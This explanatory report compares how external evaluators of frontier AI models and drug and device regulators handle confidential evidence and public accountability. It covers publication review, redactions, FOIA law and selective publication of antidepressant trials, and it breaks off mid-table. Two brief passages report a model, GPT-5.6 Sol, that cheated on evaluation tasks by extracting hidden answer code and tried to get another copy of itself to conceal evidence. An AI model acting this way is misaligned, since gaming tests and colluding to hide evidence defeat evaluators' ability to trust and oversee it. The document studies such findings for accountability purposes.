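# Confidentiality and Public Accountability in External Evaluations of Frontier AI Models: Lessons from Drug and Device Regulation

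## What has to stay secret when an outsider tests a product, and who needs to know the result?

In an external evaluation, an organisation outside the company that built an AI model (the *developer*) tests the model or reviews the developer's safety claims. This *external evaluator* may be private or part of a government. Most of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. Evaluators need information that developers keep secret, while the customers, insurers and legislators who rely on their findings usually cannot check them. Regulators of drugs and medical devices face the same conflict, because they decide what companies may sell using files that few outsiders ever read in full.

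Suppose a company wants to sell a new blood-pressure pill in the United States. It applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that decides whether drugs and higher-risk medical devices may go on sale. The company is the *sponsor*, the usual term for whoever runs a clinical trial or applies to sell a drug or device. Its application covers the pill's chemistry and manufacturing, the animal studies and the trials in people. For each main trial, the sponsor submits a *clinical study report*, a full account that often runs to thousands of pages, along with data on individual patients so that FDA statisticians can redo the sponsor's calculations. A doctor who later prescribes the pill has the label, perhaps a journal article, and whatever part of its reasoning the FDA has released.

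The AI case is a pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol by the nonprofit METR (2026). OpenAI gave METR access to the final version of the model and a "railfree" one, apparently without the usual safeguards. METR used both through an API, which let it send prompts and receive answers while the models stayed on OpenAI's computers. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought (the text a model writes while working towards an answer), and OpenAI updated its answers to an earlier METR questionnaire about risk. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text before publication.

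Several other bodies do similar work. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) does the scientific review of medicines for the European Union. *Notified bodies* are private organisations that EU states designate to certify medical devices, and they charge the manufacturers fees. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart test models for their governments. Among private evaluators, Apollo Research looks for models that might covertly work against their developers, and SecureBio tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a set of companies' replies to the nonprofit's questions, OpenAI listed both government institutes, METR, Apollo and a firm called Pattern Labs as its outside testers. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long autonomous work, deception, planning laboratory experiments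 and hacking.

### Seeing and telling

What a reviewer may see and what the reviewer may tell others are separate questions, and a generous answer to one implies nothing about the other. People tend to use a single word, "access" or "transparency", for both.

American drug law treats disclosure to outside advisers differently from disclosure to the public. Under the FDA's rules in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, the agency may show secret data to its consultants and advisory committees (panels of outside specialists) for use only in their work for the agency. Those advisers are under the same limits on disclosure as FDA employees, so a cardiologist on an advisory committee could read a sponsor's confidential file but could not repeat any of it. Under the eCFR's *Uniform access to records*, however, a record that the agency properly gives to one member of the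 public is, with some exceptions, open to everyone.

Two recent reviews of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, show the same separation in AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR saw a great deal of internal evidence and could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had the right to *redact* (remove before publication) any passage that drew on non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A few weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had drawn on only one document, the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed that entire review, but it removed nothing.

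The second question also includes who makes the final decision about disclosure. If the FDA plans to release a record that a company has marked as confidential, the company has ten working days to object. The agency then decides, and a company that loses has five working days to seek a court order. In most AI evaluations so far, a contract has settled the matter through what can be called *publication review*, a developer's right to read, comment on or approve an evaluator's text before it appears. The terms vary considerably. The companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had no right to approve the publication, whereas the GPT-5.6 Sol text required OpenAI's approval.

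METR thought it reasonable for a developer to check a report for confidential material, and it had an informal understanding that OpenAI's staff would check for nothing else. METR changed no conclusions as a result of OpenAI's review. But it told readers that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight".

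Outside evaluators can learn things in a conversation that they are not free to publish. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms on which six Apollo staff are spending four months inside OpenAI. They may talk to employees, but they may publish what they learn that way only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

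### Who has to trust the finding

The first audience for the evidence is the reviewer, who needs enough of it to catch a mistake or a false claim. For its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, written answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee, and ten business days of API access with the model's reasoning visible. But most of this evidence came from Anthropic, and METR ran only a few supplementary tests of its own. A reviewer who relies mostly on the developer's evidence also needs some assurance that it is accurate and complete.

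Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) warn in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that a developer could submit one version of a model for testing and sell another. The evaluator's results would then describe a product that nobody uses. Drug reviewers face the same problem, since the pill sold in shops has to match the pill tested in the trial.

Outside experts come next: the statisticians, clinicians and AI researchers who took no part in the review but could spot an error in it. They need the method, and enough of the data to dispute the result. The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation shows why. METR set out to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of a skilled person's work) at which the model succeeds half the time. But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate then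 depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating:

- about 11 hours if a cheating attempt counts as a failure,
- more than 270 hours if it counts as a success,
- 71 hours if METR discards those attempts, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400.

METR regarded none of these as a robust measurement, but an expert who had only the first figure could not have known that.

Experts also need to know about unpublished results. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding. In medicine, *selective publication* means publishing favourable results while recasting unfavourable ones or leaving them unpublished. Detecting it requires an independent list of the studies that exist. This is the purpose of *registration*, in which the sponsor publicly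 records a study and its planned outcomes before anyone knows the results.

The public, which here includes patients, users, journalists and most lawmakers, needs the conclusion in plain words rather than as a confidence interval, and some reason to believe the people who reached it. That means knowing who paid them, who could change the text, and whether anything important was left out. METR (2026) states at the top of its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 that the work was unpaid, that METR wrote the draft, that Anthropic could review and edit it, and that METR signed off on the final version. To address omissions, an evaluator can include a *materiality statement*, which tells readers whether withheld information affected its conclusions. Little of this reaches a general audience. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reduced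 METR's October assessment to one line, that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before, and attributed it to "an independent monitoring group".

### The reasons for secrecy

Companies and regulators give many reasons for withholding things, and the reasons differ most usefully in whom they protect.

| Reason | Drugs and devices | AI models | Whom it mainly protects |
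|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Manufacturing process | Architecture, training methods | The company |
| Other confidential commercial information | Development plans, unpublished business data | Product plans, internal measures of research speed | The company |
| Personal privacy | Trial patients, people who report side effects | People whose data is in a training set | Those people |
| Security of model weights | No counterpart | The trained model itself | The company and the public |
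| Information hazards | Rare | Ways round safeguards, dangerous technical detail | The public |
| Secret test questions | No close counterpart | Unpublished test sets and scoring methods | The evaluator and everyone who relies on its scores |

A *trade secret* is valuable information, such as a manufacturing process, that its owner takes steps to keep secret. The FDA defines it narrowly, as a plan, formula, process or device for making goods that is directly related to the production process. *Confidential commercial information* (CCI) is a much wider category, covering business information that a regulator may withhold because disclosure could harm its owner. EU bodies use "commercially confidential information" to mean much the same thing. The eCFR defines CCI partly by custom, as the type of information that businesses usually hold in strict confidence. This test is slightly uncomfortable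 because more information qualifies as companies habitually conceal more. The head of the FDA has no discretion to waive the protection for CCI, even in the public interest.

AI developers have a real commercial reason to keep their methods secret. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a rival who learns a developer's methods saves a lot of money. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's October assessment removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That could be a commercial reason for secrecy, or a public-interest one if faster AI progress is itself dangerous.

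Patient privacy is a simpler case. Under FDA rules, sponsors should remove patients' names from records before submitting them, so the reviewer does not normally learn who the patients were and rarely needs to. Privacy is more complicated in AI. Training data can contain personal material that a developer has good reason, and sometimes a legal duty, to protect, but Bucknall and colleagues note that keeping the data private also helps a developer defend itself against copyright claims.

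Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. Keeping them secure protects the developer's investment, and it protects everyone else from a thief who would run the model without its safeguards. An *information hazard* is true information that could help someone cause serious harm if published. Details of a model's safeguards can qualify, since they may help an attacker get around those safeguards. These details are also useful to competitors. The FDA's rules exempt classified national-security records, but an ordinary drug application will rarely need that exemption.

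The last row of the table concerns secrets that the evaluator keeps from the developer. If test questions leak into a model's training data, a high score may reflect memorization. If the scoring method leaks, developers can tailor the model to score well. Some questions, such as those about hacking, may also be hazardous in themselves. Testing through an API makes these secrets harder to keep, because the questions pass through the developer's own computers. Bucknall and colleagues define $P_M$ as what the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator and $R_E$ as what the evaluator requires for the test. Likewise, $P_E$ is what the evaluator wants to keep from the owner, and $R_M$ is what the owner requires. There is a privacy problem if $P_M \cap R_E$ is not empty, and a *mutual* privacy problem if $P_E \cap R_M$ is not empty either. Drug review mostly has only the first overlap, and the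 law resolves it by denying approval to a sponsor that withholds the required file. The second rarely arises because sponsors run the trials themselves and the regulator checks their work.

Regulators also need some secrecy so that their staff can discuss matters frankly. The eCFR's *Policy on disclosure of Food and Drug Administration records* commits the FDA to "the fullest possible disclosure", subject to that need and to privacy, trade secrets and confidential commercial information (CCI).

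### Why neither extreme works

Publishing everything would reveal patients' private information, give away model weights and compromise the tests. It would also lead developers to show evaluators less, at least where no law requires them to show anything. OpenAI told METR about internal incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol had misbehaved, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence, and METR counted that openness in OpenAI's favour. A developer that expected every such record to become public would have a strong motive to share fewer of them or write fewer down. Brundage and colleagues also point out that much of the material takes an expert to interpret, so most readers would learn little from it.

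Publishing only the verdict fails for a different reason. When the FDA refuses to approve a drug application in its present form, it sends the sponsor a *complete response letter* explaining why. Someone who knows only about the refusal can't tell whether the drug harmed patients or the factory failed an inspection. The difference matters to a patient in a trial of a similar drug.

An accurate verdict can also mislead. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares two versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the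 private figures that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A one-word verdict of "safe" would have left out that possibility.

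## How did drug regulators judge secret data and keep their decisions credible?

To sell its blood-pressure pill in the United States, the company in the earlier example sends the FDA a *new drug application*, or NDA. The FDA does most of its review in private. Until it approves the pill, the FDA will not even confirm that the application exists, unless someone has already made that public.

### What the sponsor has to hand over

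The eCFR's *Content and format of an NDA* requires the sponsor to submit reports of every study of the drug that it sponsored, along with any other relevant information it has obtained from any source. This includes unpublished papers, experience from sales abroad, and a list of countries where the drug was withdrawn from the market over safety or effectiveness. If the sponsor abandoned a controlled trial (one with a comparison group), it must still submit the protocol (the trial's written plan) and a brief account of the results. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), the printed edition of the same rules, the FDA can refuse an application that leaves out one of the sponsor's own studies without explaining the omission.

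The sponsor also submits tables of data on each patient in the main trials and the earliest human studies, and it can omit a table only if the FDA has agreed in advance that reviewers won't need it. For anyone who died during a study, or left it because of an adverse event (a medical problem that arose during the trial), the sponsor sends the *case report form*, on which the trial's doctors recorded what happened to that person. Unless the FDA waives this requirement for a particular study, it covers patients who took a placebo and applies whether or not anyone blames the drug, so the sponsor can't leave out a death because it considers the death irrelevant.

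The FDA can also request samples of the drug. The sponsor must then supply four, each large enough for the agency to run every test in the application three times, and these generally go to at least two FDA laboratories. The sponsor has to update its safety data four months after applying, and again if it resubmits after a refusal. If reviewers request more patient records and the sponsor takes longer than 30 days to provide them, the FDA may extend the review.

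### Redoing the analysis and visiting the clinics

The FDA first takes up to 60 days to decide whether it can accept the application for review. It then divides the file among specialists, including physicians, statisticians, toxicologists and chemists. The sponsor's trial report has to describe both the analysis planned in the protocol and the one the sponsor used, so a reviewer can see whether they differ.

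For the blood-pressure pill, an FDA statistician would use the patient data to recalculate the average reduction in blood pressure in each group. The statistician would then check whether the benefit disappears if the patients who dropped out are assumed to have done badly, and whether it comes almost entirely from one hospital. A physician would read the case report forms and, if the sponsor had classified several collapses as accidental falls, might suspect that the pill was making people faint. Neither reviewer could do much of this with only a journal article or even a good summary table.

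The FDA also sends inspectors to some of the clinics that ran the trials, because a correct calculation from invented data is worthless. It tends to pick sites that enrolled many patients or produced odd results. At each site, inspectors compare the sponsor's data with the original medical charts and check that the patients existed and gave consent. If the records look unreliable, reviewers can exclude the site and rerun the analysis. The U.S. Code makes it an offence to refuse entry to an inspector or to withhold records that a company must show by law. For studies of how much of a drug reaches the bloodstream, refusing an inspection is also grounds for rejecting the drug.

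However, FDA inspectors visit few clinical trial sites. The US health department's inspector general estimated in 2007 that they had visited about 1% over the previous several years. The system therefore depends heavily on deterrence. Lying to a federal agency is a crime that carries up to five years in prison, and the FDA can refuse an application that contains a false statement about something important. If the FDA finds a pattern of false data, it can stop reviewing the company's other applications until it is satisfied that they are reliable. It can also ban people convicted of certain crimes from working for drug companies.

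The FDA's rules allow 180 days for this first round, though the agency and the sponsor can agree on a different period. At the end, the FDA sends the sponsor either an approval letter or a complete response letter.

### The public meeting

The FDA sometimes takes a difficult application to an advisory committee during its review. For a drug with a new active ingredient, it must either do this or explain in its decision letter why it did not. Data in a pending application are normally confidential, but once the application's existence is public, the head of the FDA may release a summary of selected safety and effectiveness data for an open meeting.

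Before an FDA advisory committee meets, the agency posts briefing documents written by the sponsor and by its own staff. At the meeting, both present their analyses and answer the committee's questions, and members of the public, often patients, can speak. The committee members then usually vote on specific questions, such as whether the benefits outweigh the risks. They explain their votes under their own names, and the FDA publishes a transcript. The committee's advice doesn't bind the agency, but anyone can compare the sponsor's reading of the evidence with the staff's, and if the FDA goes against the vote, it has to explain why.

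Sarepta's drug eteplirsen strained this arrangement. It treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. About 13% of patients have the mutation it targets, according to the court opinion in *Seife v. Food and Drug Administration et al* (Justia, 2020). Sarepta's placebo-controlled trial enrolled only twelve boys and lasted 28 weeks. At a 2016 meeting, patients' families argued for approval, but most of the advisory committee found the evidence insufficient. The FDA approved the drug anyway, a decision that *Law Clinics Win Battle Over 2016 FOIA Amendment's Meaning* (Perez, 2022) calls controversial.

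### What the FDA published afterwards

Approval opens part of the file. The rules in the Code of Federal Regulations work roughly as follows.

| Stage | What outsiders can get |
|---|---|
| Under review, existence not public | Nothing |
| Under review, existence public | At the discretion of the head of the FDA, a summary of selected safety and effectiveness data |
| After approval | Summaries of the safety and effectiveness data; side-effect reports without names; letters between the FDA and the sponsor, minus exempt material; protocols, unless they are trade secrets or CCI |
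| Once the FDA could approve a generic copy | All the safety and effectiveness data, on request, barring "extraordinary circumstances" |
| Usually never | Manufacturing methods, exact formulas, production and sales figures |

The summaries in the third row disclose less than they seem to. They are explicitly not a substitute for the full study reports, and the sponsor may write the first draft of the main summary, which FDA staff then review and may revise. An outsider who has only that summary could be reading the sponsor's account of its own drug, published under the FDA's name.

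The reviewers' own documents are much better. Since 2007 Congress has required the FDA to post them within 30 days of approving a drug with a new active ingredient. They include a summary of each specialist's conclusions, any disagreements within the team, and how the agency settled them. They also list the staff who took part in the decision and agreed to be named. Managers may not alter a scientific review once it is final.

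For eteplirsen, these documents revealed a serious dispute within the FDA. Janet Woodcock, then head of the agency's drug centre, approved the drug against the advice of its own reviewers. Ellis Unger, a senior official who thought the evidence inadequate, appealed to the head of the FDA, Robert Califf, who let Woodcock's decision stand. Publishing the documents did not make the approval look stronger, but it let doctors and insurers read the best case against the drug, written by someone who had seen the whole file.

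### Europe's two teams

The EMA's main committee for human medicines, whose members come from the national regulators, appoints two of them to lead the assessment of an application. In the standard procedure, each one assembles a team, usually at their home regulator, and the two teams assess the application separately before the whole committee discusses it. The committee has 210 days to give an opinion, not counting the time the sponsor spends answering questions. The European Commission then makes the binding decision.

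The teams work mainly from clinical study reports and the sponsor's summaries. They can request an inspection or further analyses, but the EMA has not routinely collected patient-level data and rerun the sponsor's statistics, and it only began a pilot of this in 2022. Having two teams protects well against one assessor's blind spot, but less well against a mistake in the sponsor's dataset, since both teams may be reading a report based on that mistake. The FDA has only one review team, but that team can examine the patient-level data itself.

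After the Commission's decision, the EMA publishes a *European Public Assessment Report*. It describes the evidence, the objections raised during the review and the committee's reasons, with commercially confidential information removed. Members who disagreed can have their reasons attached.

Both agencies have asked people to accept conclusions drawn from evidence they cannot see. People have mostly done so, most plausibly because the sponsor does not control the review and cannot sell its product without approval. An AI developer, by contrast, can release its model whatever METR concludes.

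The European system also suggests that the power to refuse approval and the published reasons matter more for credibility than public meetings or even reanalysis of the data. The EMA's committee normally meets in private and its assessors have mostly done without patient-level data, yet European doctors have relied on its approvals much as American doctors rely on the FDA's. This comparison covers only two agencies, though, and both had years of past decisions for people to judge them by, which a new evaluator would not have.

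### The laws that keep the file closed

An FDA reviewer who warns the public about something in a sponsor's file could face criminal charges. *Disclosure of confidential information generally* (2021), the section of the U.S. Code better known as the Trade Secrets Act, makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose, without legal authority, a company's trade secrets, processes or operations, or confidential figures such as its profits and losses. The penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and the employee must also be fired. Reviewers face no comparable penalty for withholding information the public ought to know.

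Section 301(j) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main American drug law, is narrower. It covers only a trade-secret "method or process", and it forbids anyone who obtained one through the FDA's reviews or inspections to use it for personal advantage or reveal it outside the health department and the courts. Officials can't use the section to withhold anything from either chamber of Congress, or from a committee with authority over the subject. Such a committee could therefore learn how Sarepta makes eteplirsen, even though the FDA couldn't tell the doctors who prescribe it.

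The third law is the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966, which lets anyone request records from a federal agency. The fourth of its nine exemptions covers trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that is "privileged or confidential". FOIA itself only *allows* an agency to withhold exempt records. But courts have generally read the Trade Secrets Act as covering at least as much as exemption 4, so releasing a record that falls under the exemption is a crime unless another law authorises it. The head of the FDA therefore cannot release such a record just because doing so would serve the public interest.

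An FDA regulation, 21 CFR 20.61, defines trade secrets and CCI and gives companies the right to object before a release. According to the eCFR, a company's designation of a passage as confidential expires after ten years. If someone sues for records that the FDA has withheld on these grounds, the agency requires the company to join the case and defend the secrecy itself. A company that doesn't join risks losing the protection. This makes some sense, because the company knows best what a rival could do with the information. But a journalist who wants trial data usually has to fight both the government and a drug company.

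### How a newspaper's request about food stamps widened the exemption

For 45 years, whether information was "confidential" under exemption 4 depended mainly on whether releasing it would cause harm. The Justice Department's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* traces this test to a 1974 appeals court decision, *National Parks*. Business information was confidential if its release would make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future, or would cause "substantial harm" to the supplying company's competitive position. In 1992 the same court made an exception for information that companies supplied voluntarily, which was confidential if they did not customarily publish it.

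Drug applications stayed under the stricter test because companies had to submit them to sell a new drug. That requirement also made it hard to argue that publication would stop sponsors from submitting data, so in practice the argument was about competition. Someone who wanted a table of side effects could reply that releasing it might embarrass the sponsor but would be of little use to a rival.

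A case about food stamps ended this. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop in the country took in food stamps every year. The department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 shops but withheld the amounts. After a two-day trial, a judge found the predicted harm to the shops speculative and ordered the department to release the figures. The department accepted the ruling, but the Food Marketing Institute, a trade group for grocers, took the case to the Supreme Court.

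In June 2019 the Court ruled for the grocers. The majority relied on a dictionary from the time of FOIA's passage, which defined "confidential" as "private" or "secret" and did not mention competitive harm. They held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it "under an assurance of privacy". They left open whether the assurance is always necessary. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by two other justices, agreed that the old test was too strict but would still have required some genuine harm to the owner's business.

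Before 2019, the FDA or the sponsor had to show what harm would follow from releasing a drug trial result to keep it confidential. Under the new reading, they can rely in large part on the company having always kept such results private. The Justice Department also advised agencies that an assurance of privacy can be implied, for example by a long history of protecting similar records, which the FDA has.

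Eteplirsen became an early test. Charles Seife, a science writer and journalism professor, sued the FDA in 2017 for records of the drug's approval. According to Justia's *Seife v. FDA, et al* (2022), the agencies produced more than 45,000 pages, some with redactions under exemption 4. The Justice Department's *Seife v. FDA* (2020) says the passages still in dispute concerned the trial's procedures, its results, its exploratory endpoints (secondary measurements from which researchers hope to get ideas) and adverse events that the drug's maker, Sarepta, regarded as unrelated to the drug. An outside statistician would want exactly this information. The trial judge ruled against Seife, finding that Sarepta had kept the information private and that the government had given an assurance of privacy.

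The appeals court read the law more favorably to Seife, but he still lost and the trial data stayed private. In 2016 Congress had amended FOIA so that an agency must reasonably foresee harm before it withholds a record. Crowell's *Second Circuit Holds FOIA Exemption 4 Still Requires Showing of “Competitive Harm”* (2022), a law firm's note to clients, reports that this was the first appeals court to decide how the amendment affects exemption 4. The court held that withholding a record under the exemption still requires some competitive harm, though the harm no longer has to be "substantial". So harm still mattered in some courts after *Argus Leader*, but requesters had much less to argue about.

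The ruling left agencies one way to publish information that would otherwise be confidential. If an agency tells companies before they submit information that it intends to publish it, the Justice Department considers the information no longer confidential once submitted. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), an American consumer group, points out in *Toward Greater Transparency at FDA* (2025) that the FDA could do this for anything except trade secrets, but in practice does not. For some records, the FDA would first have to change its own regulations, and CSPI thinks a change in the statute might be necessary to protect the agency in court.

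### What stayed in the files

Some of the secrecy protects very little. The FDA treats the existence of a new drug application as confidential and declines to confirm it, even when the sponsor has already told its shareholders. CSPI cites a study which found that 97.6% of new drug applications in 2016 were publicly disclosed, mostly in press releases or investor filings and usually within a week of the application.

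Other gaps matter more. In December 2025 CSPI was still asking the FDA to release the clinical study reports behind its approvals and the final reports of studies it orders after approval. It also wanted the agency to post inspection reports without waiting for a request, and to post review documents when it approves a new use for an old drug. The published reviews are often detailed and frank, but they contain the reviewer's account of the data rather than the data itself, so an outside statistician can follow the argument but can't rerun the analysis.

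That leaves a gap in the checking. If an FDA statistician makes a mistake about the blood-pressure pill, a colleague may notice it. Outside the agency, the sponsor is usually the only party with the full dataset, and it has good reason to report a mistake that counts against the pill but little reason to report one that counts in its favour.

The reviewers knew things they could not share. By the end of the review, they had read every trial the sponsor had run, including any failed trials that were never published in a medical journal.

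## What did hidden trial results cost, and did compulsory registration fix it?

Antidepressants provide the clearest measure of how much medical journals' accounts of drug trials differed from the FDA's. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the agency's reviews of 12 drugs, including Prozac, Paxil and Zoloft, with the journal articles about the same trials. Erick Turner, the lead author, had been a medical reviewer at the FDA.

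The FDA approved the 12 drugs between 1987 and 2004. Its reviews covered 74 short-term, placebo-controlled trials in 12,564 adults. Each trial had a *primary outcome*, the measurement its protocol named in advance as the main test of the drug. Turner's team recorded whether the FDA thought the drug had beaten the placebo on that measurement. They then looked for a journal article about the trial, and if they found none, they asked the company, as a last resort by certified letter. When they found an article, they assumed readers would take the first comparison in its results as the main finding.

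| The FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

("Questionable" mostly means that the drug failed on the primary outcome but did well on several secondary ones.)

The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, or 51%. Without the 23 unpublished trials, only one of which was positive, the share rises to 37 of 51, or 73%. The FDA judged 11 of the remaining trials negative or questionable, but the journal articles presented them as positive. Counting those as positive gives 48 of 51, or 94%. A psychiatrist who read every article would have seen only three of the 36 negative or questionable trials reported as such.

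The 11 recast trials are a subtler problem than the missing ones, because a reader could have the article and still not see what had happened. A trial might measure depression in several ways, fail on the one its protocol had named as the primary outcome, and be published with a more favorable measure at the top of the results. Nine of the 11 articles omitted the failed primary outcome, and the other two reported it less prominently than a positive result.

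### How much better the drugs looked

Turner's team also estimated how much the drugs helped. They used *Hedges's g*, the difference between the average scores of the drug and placebo groups, divided by the standard deviation (how much patients' scores vary). By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is medium. The average effect was 0.31 across all the trials in the FDA's reviews and 0.41 in the journals, about a third larger. The published effect was larger for all 12 drugs, by 11% to 69%.

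Using the FDA's figures for only the published trials gives an effect of 0.37. So a little over half of the inflation came from leaving trials out, and the rest came from how authors reported the trials they published.

Many articles and reviews did not give the averages and standard deviations, so the team worked backwards from the *p*-values, using

$$g = t\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_{\text{drug}}}+\frac{1}{n_{\text{placebo}}}}$$

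where $t$ is the test statistic that corresponds to the *p*-value and each $n$ is the number of patients in a group. The same formula helps to explain why so many trials failed. A typical trial had about 150 patients. With 75 in each group, a result becomes statistically significant when $t$ reaches about 1.98, which means an observed effect of about 0.32. The average effect in the FDA's data was 0.31, so a trial of that size had roughly an even chance of success. This is only a rough calculation, since some trials compared several doses with one placebo group, but it fits the 51% that the FDA found.

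It also suggests that the success rate reported in the journals, 94%, was implausibly high. Even if the real effect had been 0.41, only about 70% of trials that size should have succeeded. An alert reader might have questioned the 94% figure but could not have known which trials were missing. Turner and colleagues point out that none of the many statistical tests for this sort of bias is known to detect it reliably.

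All 12 drugs still beat the placebo when Turner's team pooled the trials of each one. But the journals exaggerated the benefit, which doctors have to weigh against side effects and cost. Researchers who used the published figure to plan a new trial would also have recruited far too few patients, making the trial more likely to fail. A trial needs about 95 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.41, but about 165 to have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.31.

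The study is limited to one class of drugs and to their benefits, although Turner and colleagues mention earlier reports of selective publication about the harms of the painkiller Vioxx and of antidepressants in children. They left out articles that combined several trials, so a few of the trials they counted as unpublished had appeared in such articles. They also could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the results or journals had rejected them. The unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones, and well-funded companies had run them to international guidelines, which weakens the argument that some were too flawed to publish. Turner and colleagues thought the volunteers in these trials were owed at least a public explanation.

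### Why the FDA's knowledge didn't reach doctors

The FDA itself had not been misled, because its statisticians had the protocols and the raw data. Companies also had to tell it in advance about any trial they intended to use in an application. In effect, the agency kept a complete register of trials and results, mostly for its own use.

But in approving a drug, the FDA decides only whether it works well enough and is safe enough to sell. It can reasonably approve a drug after several failed trials, because a small trial of a modestly effective drug can easily fail. The FDA had no control over what the company then sent to a journal, and it had little reason to look for misleading articles, since its own decision didn't depend on them.

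The reviews of approved drugs were not strictly secret either. Turner's team found the reviews of the four newest drugs on the FDA's website, and for the eight older ones used paper copies that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. A family doctor in 1995 would have had to know that these reviews existed, request them, wait, and then pick the trial results out of long technical documents. Doctors instead read journals, and so did the specialists who summarised the evidence for them.

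### Three ways to make a trial public

The obvious remedy was a public list of trials like the FDA's. The US government had opened one, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but sponsors were slow to use it. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members ran leading journals, announced that they would consider a trial for publication only if its sponsor had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The rule took effect in 2005, and the rate of registration rose by 73% within five months that year, according to *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022).

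The editors' rule works because a company that might want to publish a success has to register the trial before it knows the result. If the trial then fails, the entry stays on the register with its planned outcomes, and anyone can see that the results are missing or that a paper has changed the main measurement. But the editors could not make a sponsor register a trial if it never wanted a journal article, and they could not make anyone report a failure.

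Congress went further in the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, which required sponsors to register most trials of FDA-regulated drugs and devices and to post a summary of the results, whether or not a journal published them. The law doesn't cover Phase 1 trials (small early studies, mainly of safety) or small feasibility studies of devices. A detailed rule that took effect in 2017 extended the results requirement to products the FDA had not approved. Before then, a company could drop a drug after a bad trial and never have to post the result. The 2017 rule also made sponsors post the protocol and statistical analysis plan, so readers can check whether the reported outcomes match the planned ones.

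Results are due one year after *primary completion*, when the trial collects its last measurement of the primary outcome. They are tables showing how many patients started and finished, what happened on each planned outcome, and what adverse events occurred. A company seeking approval for a new product or a new use can delay them if it certifies this intention before the deadline. It can then generally wait until shortly after the FDA's decision, for up to two more years. The delay means the company does not have to show rivals its results while its application is pending.

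The European Union's Clinical Trials Regulation has applied since January 2022. Sponsors enter their trials in a shared database, the Clinical Trials Information System (CTIS). They must add a summary of the results, and another for laypeople, within a year of a trial's end. Information in the database is public unless there is a specific reason to keep it secret, such as protecting personal data or confidential commercial information (CCI). CCI loses this protection if there is "an overriding public interest in disclosure", an exception that American law doesn't give the head of the FDA.

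At first, the EU let sponsors defer publishing even a trial's protocol for up to seven years after the trial ended, depending on the type of trial. EMA's *Revised CTIS Transparency Rules* (2023) abolished these deferrals with effect from 18 June 2024. For trials that test whether a medicine works (Phases 2 and 3) or study one already on sale, the protocol now becomes public as soon as the first country decides on the application to run the trial. The results become public when the sponsor submits them.

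The rules still protect some commercial information. If an early trial involves only adults, its protocol and results stay hidden until 30 months after it ends, although its title, sponsor and locations are public from the start. This category includes studies that compare a copy of a drug with the original. If an early trial includes children, its protocol and results become public when the results are submitted. For trials that combine Phases 1 and 2, sponsors can leave exact doses out of the first public entry. Sponsors can also redact commercially confidential information from the documents they publish.

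In exchange for earlier publication, the EMA publishes fewer kinds of document. It never publishes the national regulators' assessments of a trial, their inspection reports, or their questions to sponsors. This was probably a good trade, because the EMA conceded that heavily redacted documents are of limited use to patients or anyone else, and a protocol is much more useful before the results come out than seven years later.

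| | What the sponsor must make public | When | Permitted delay | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal editors' rule, 2005 | The trial's existence and planned outcomes | Before the first patient enrols | None | Journals refuse the article |
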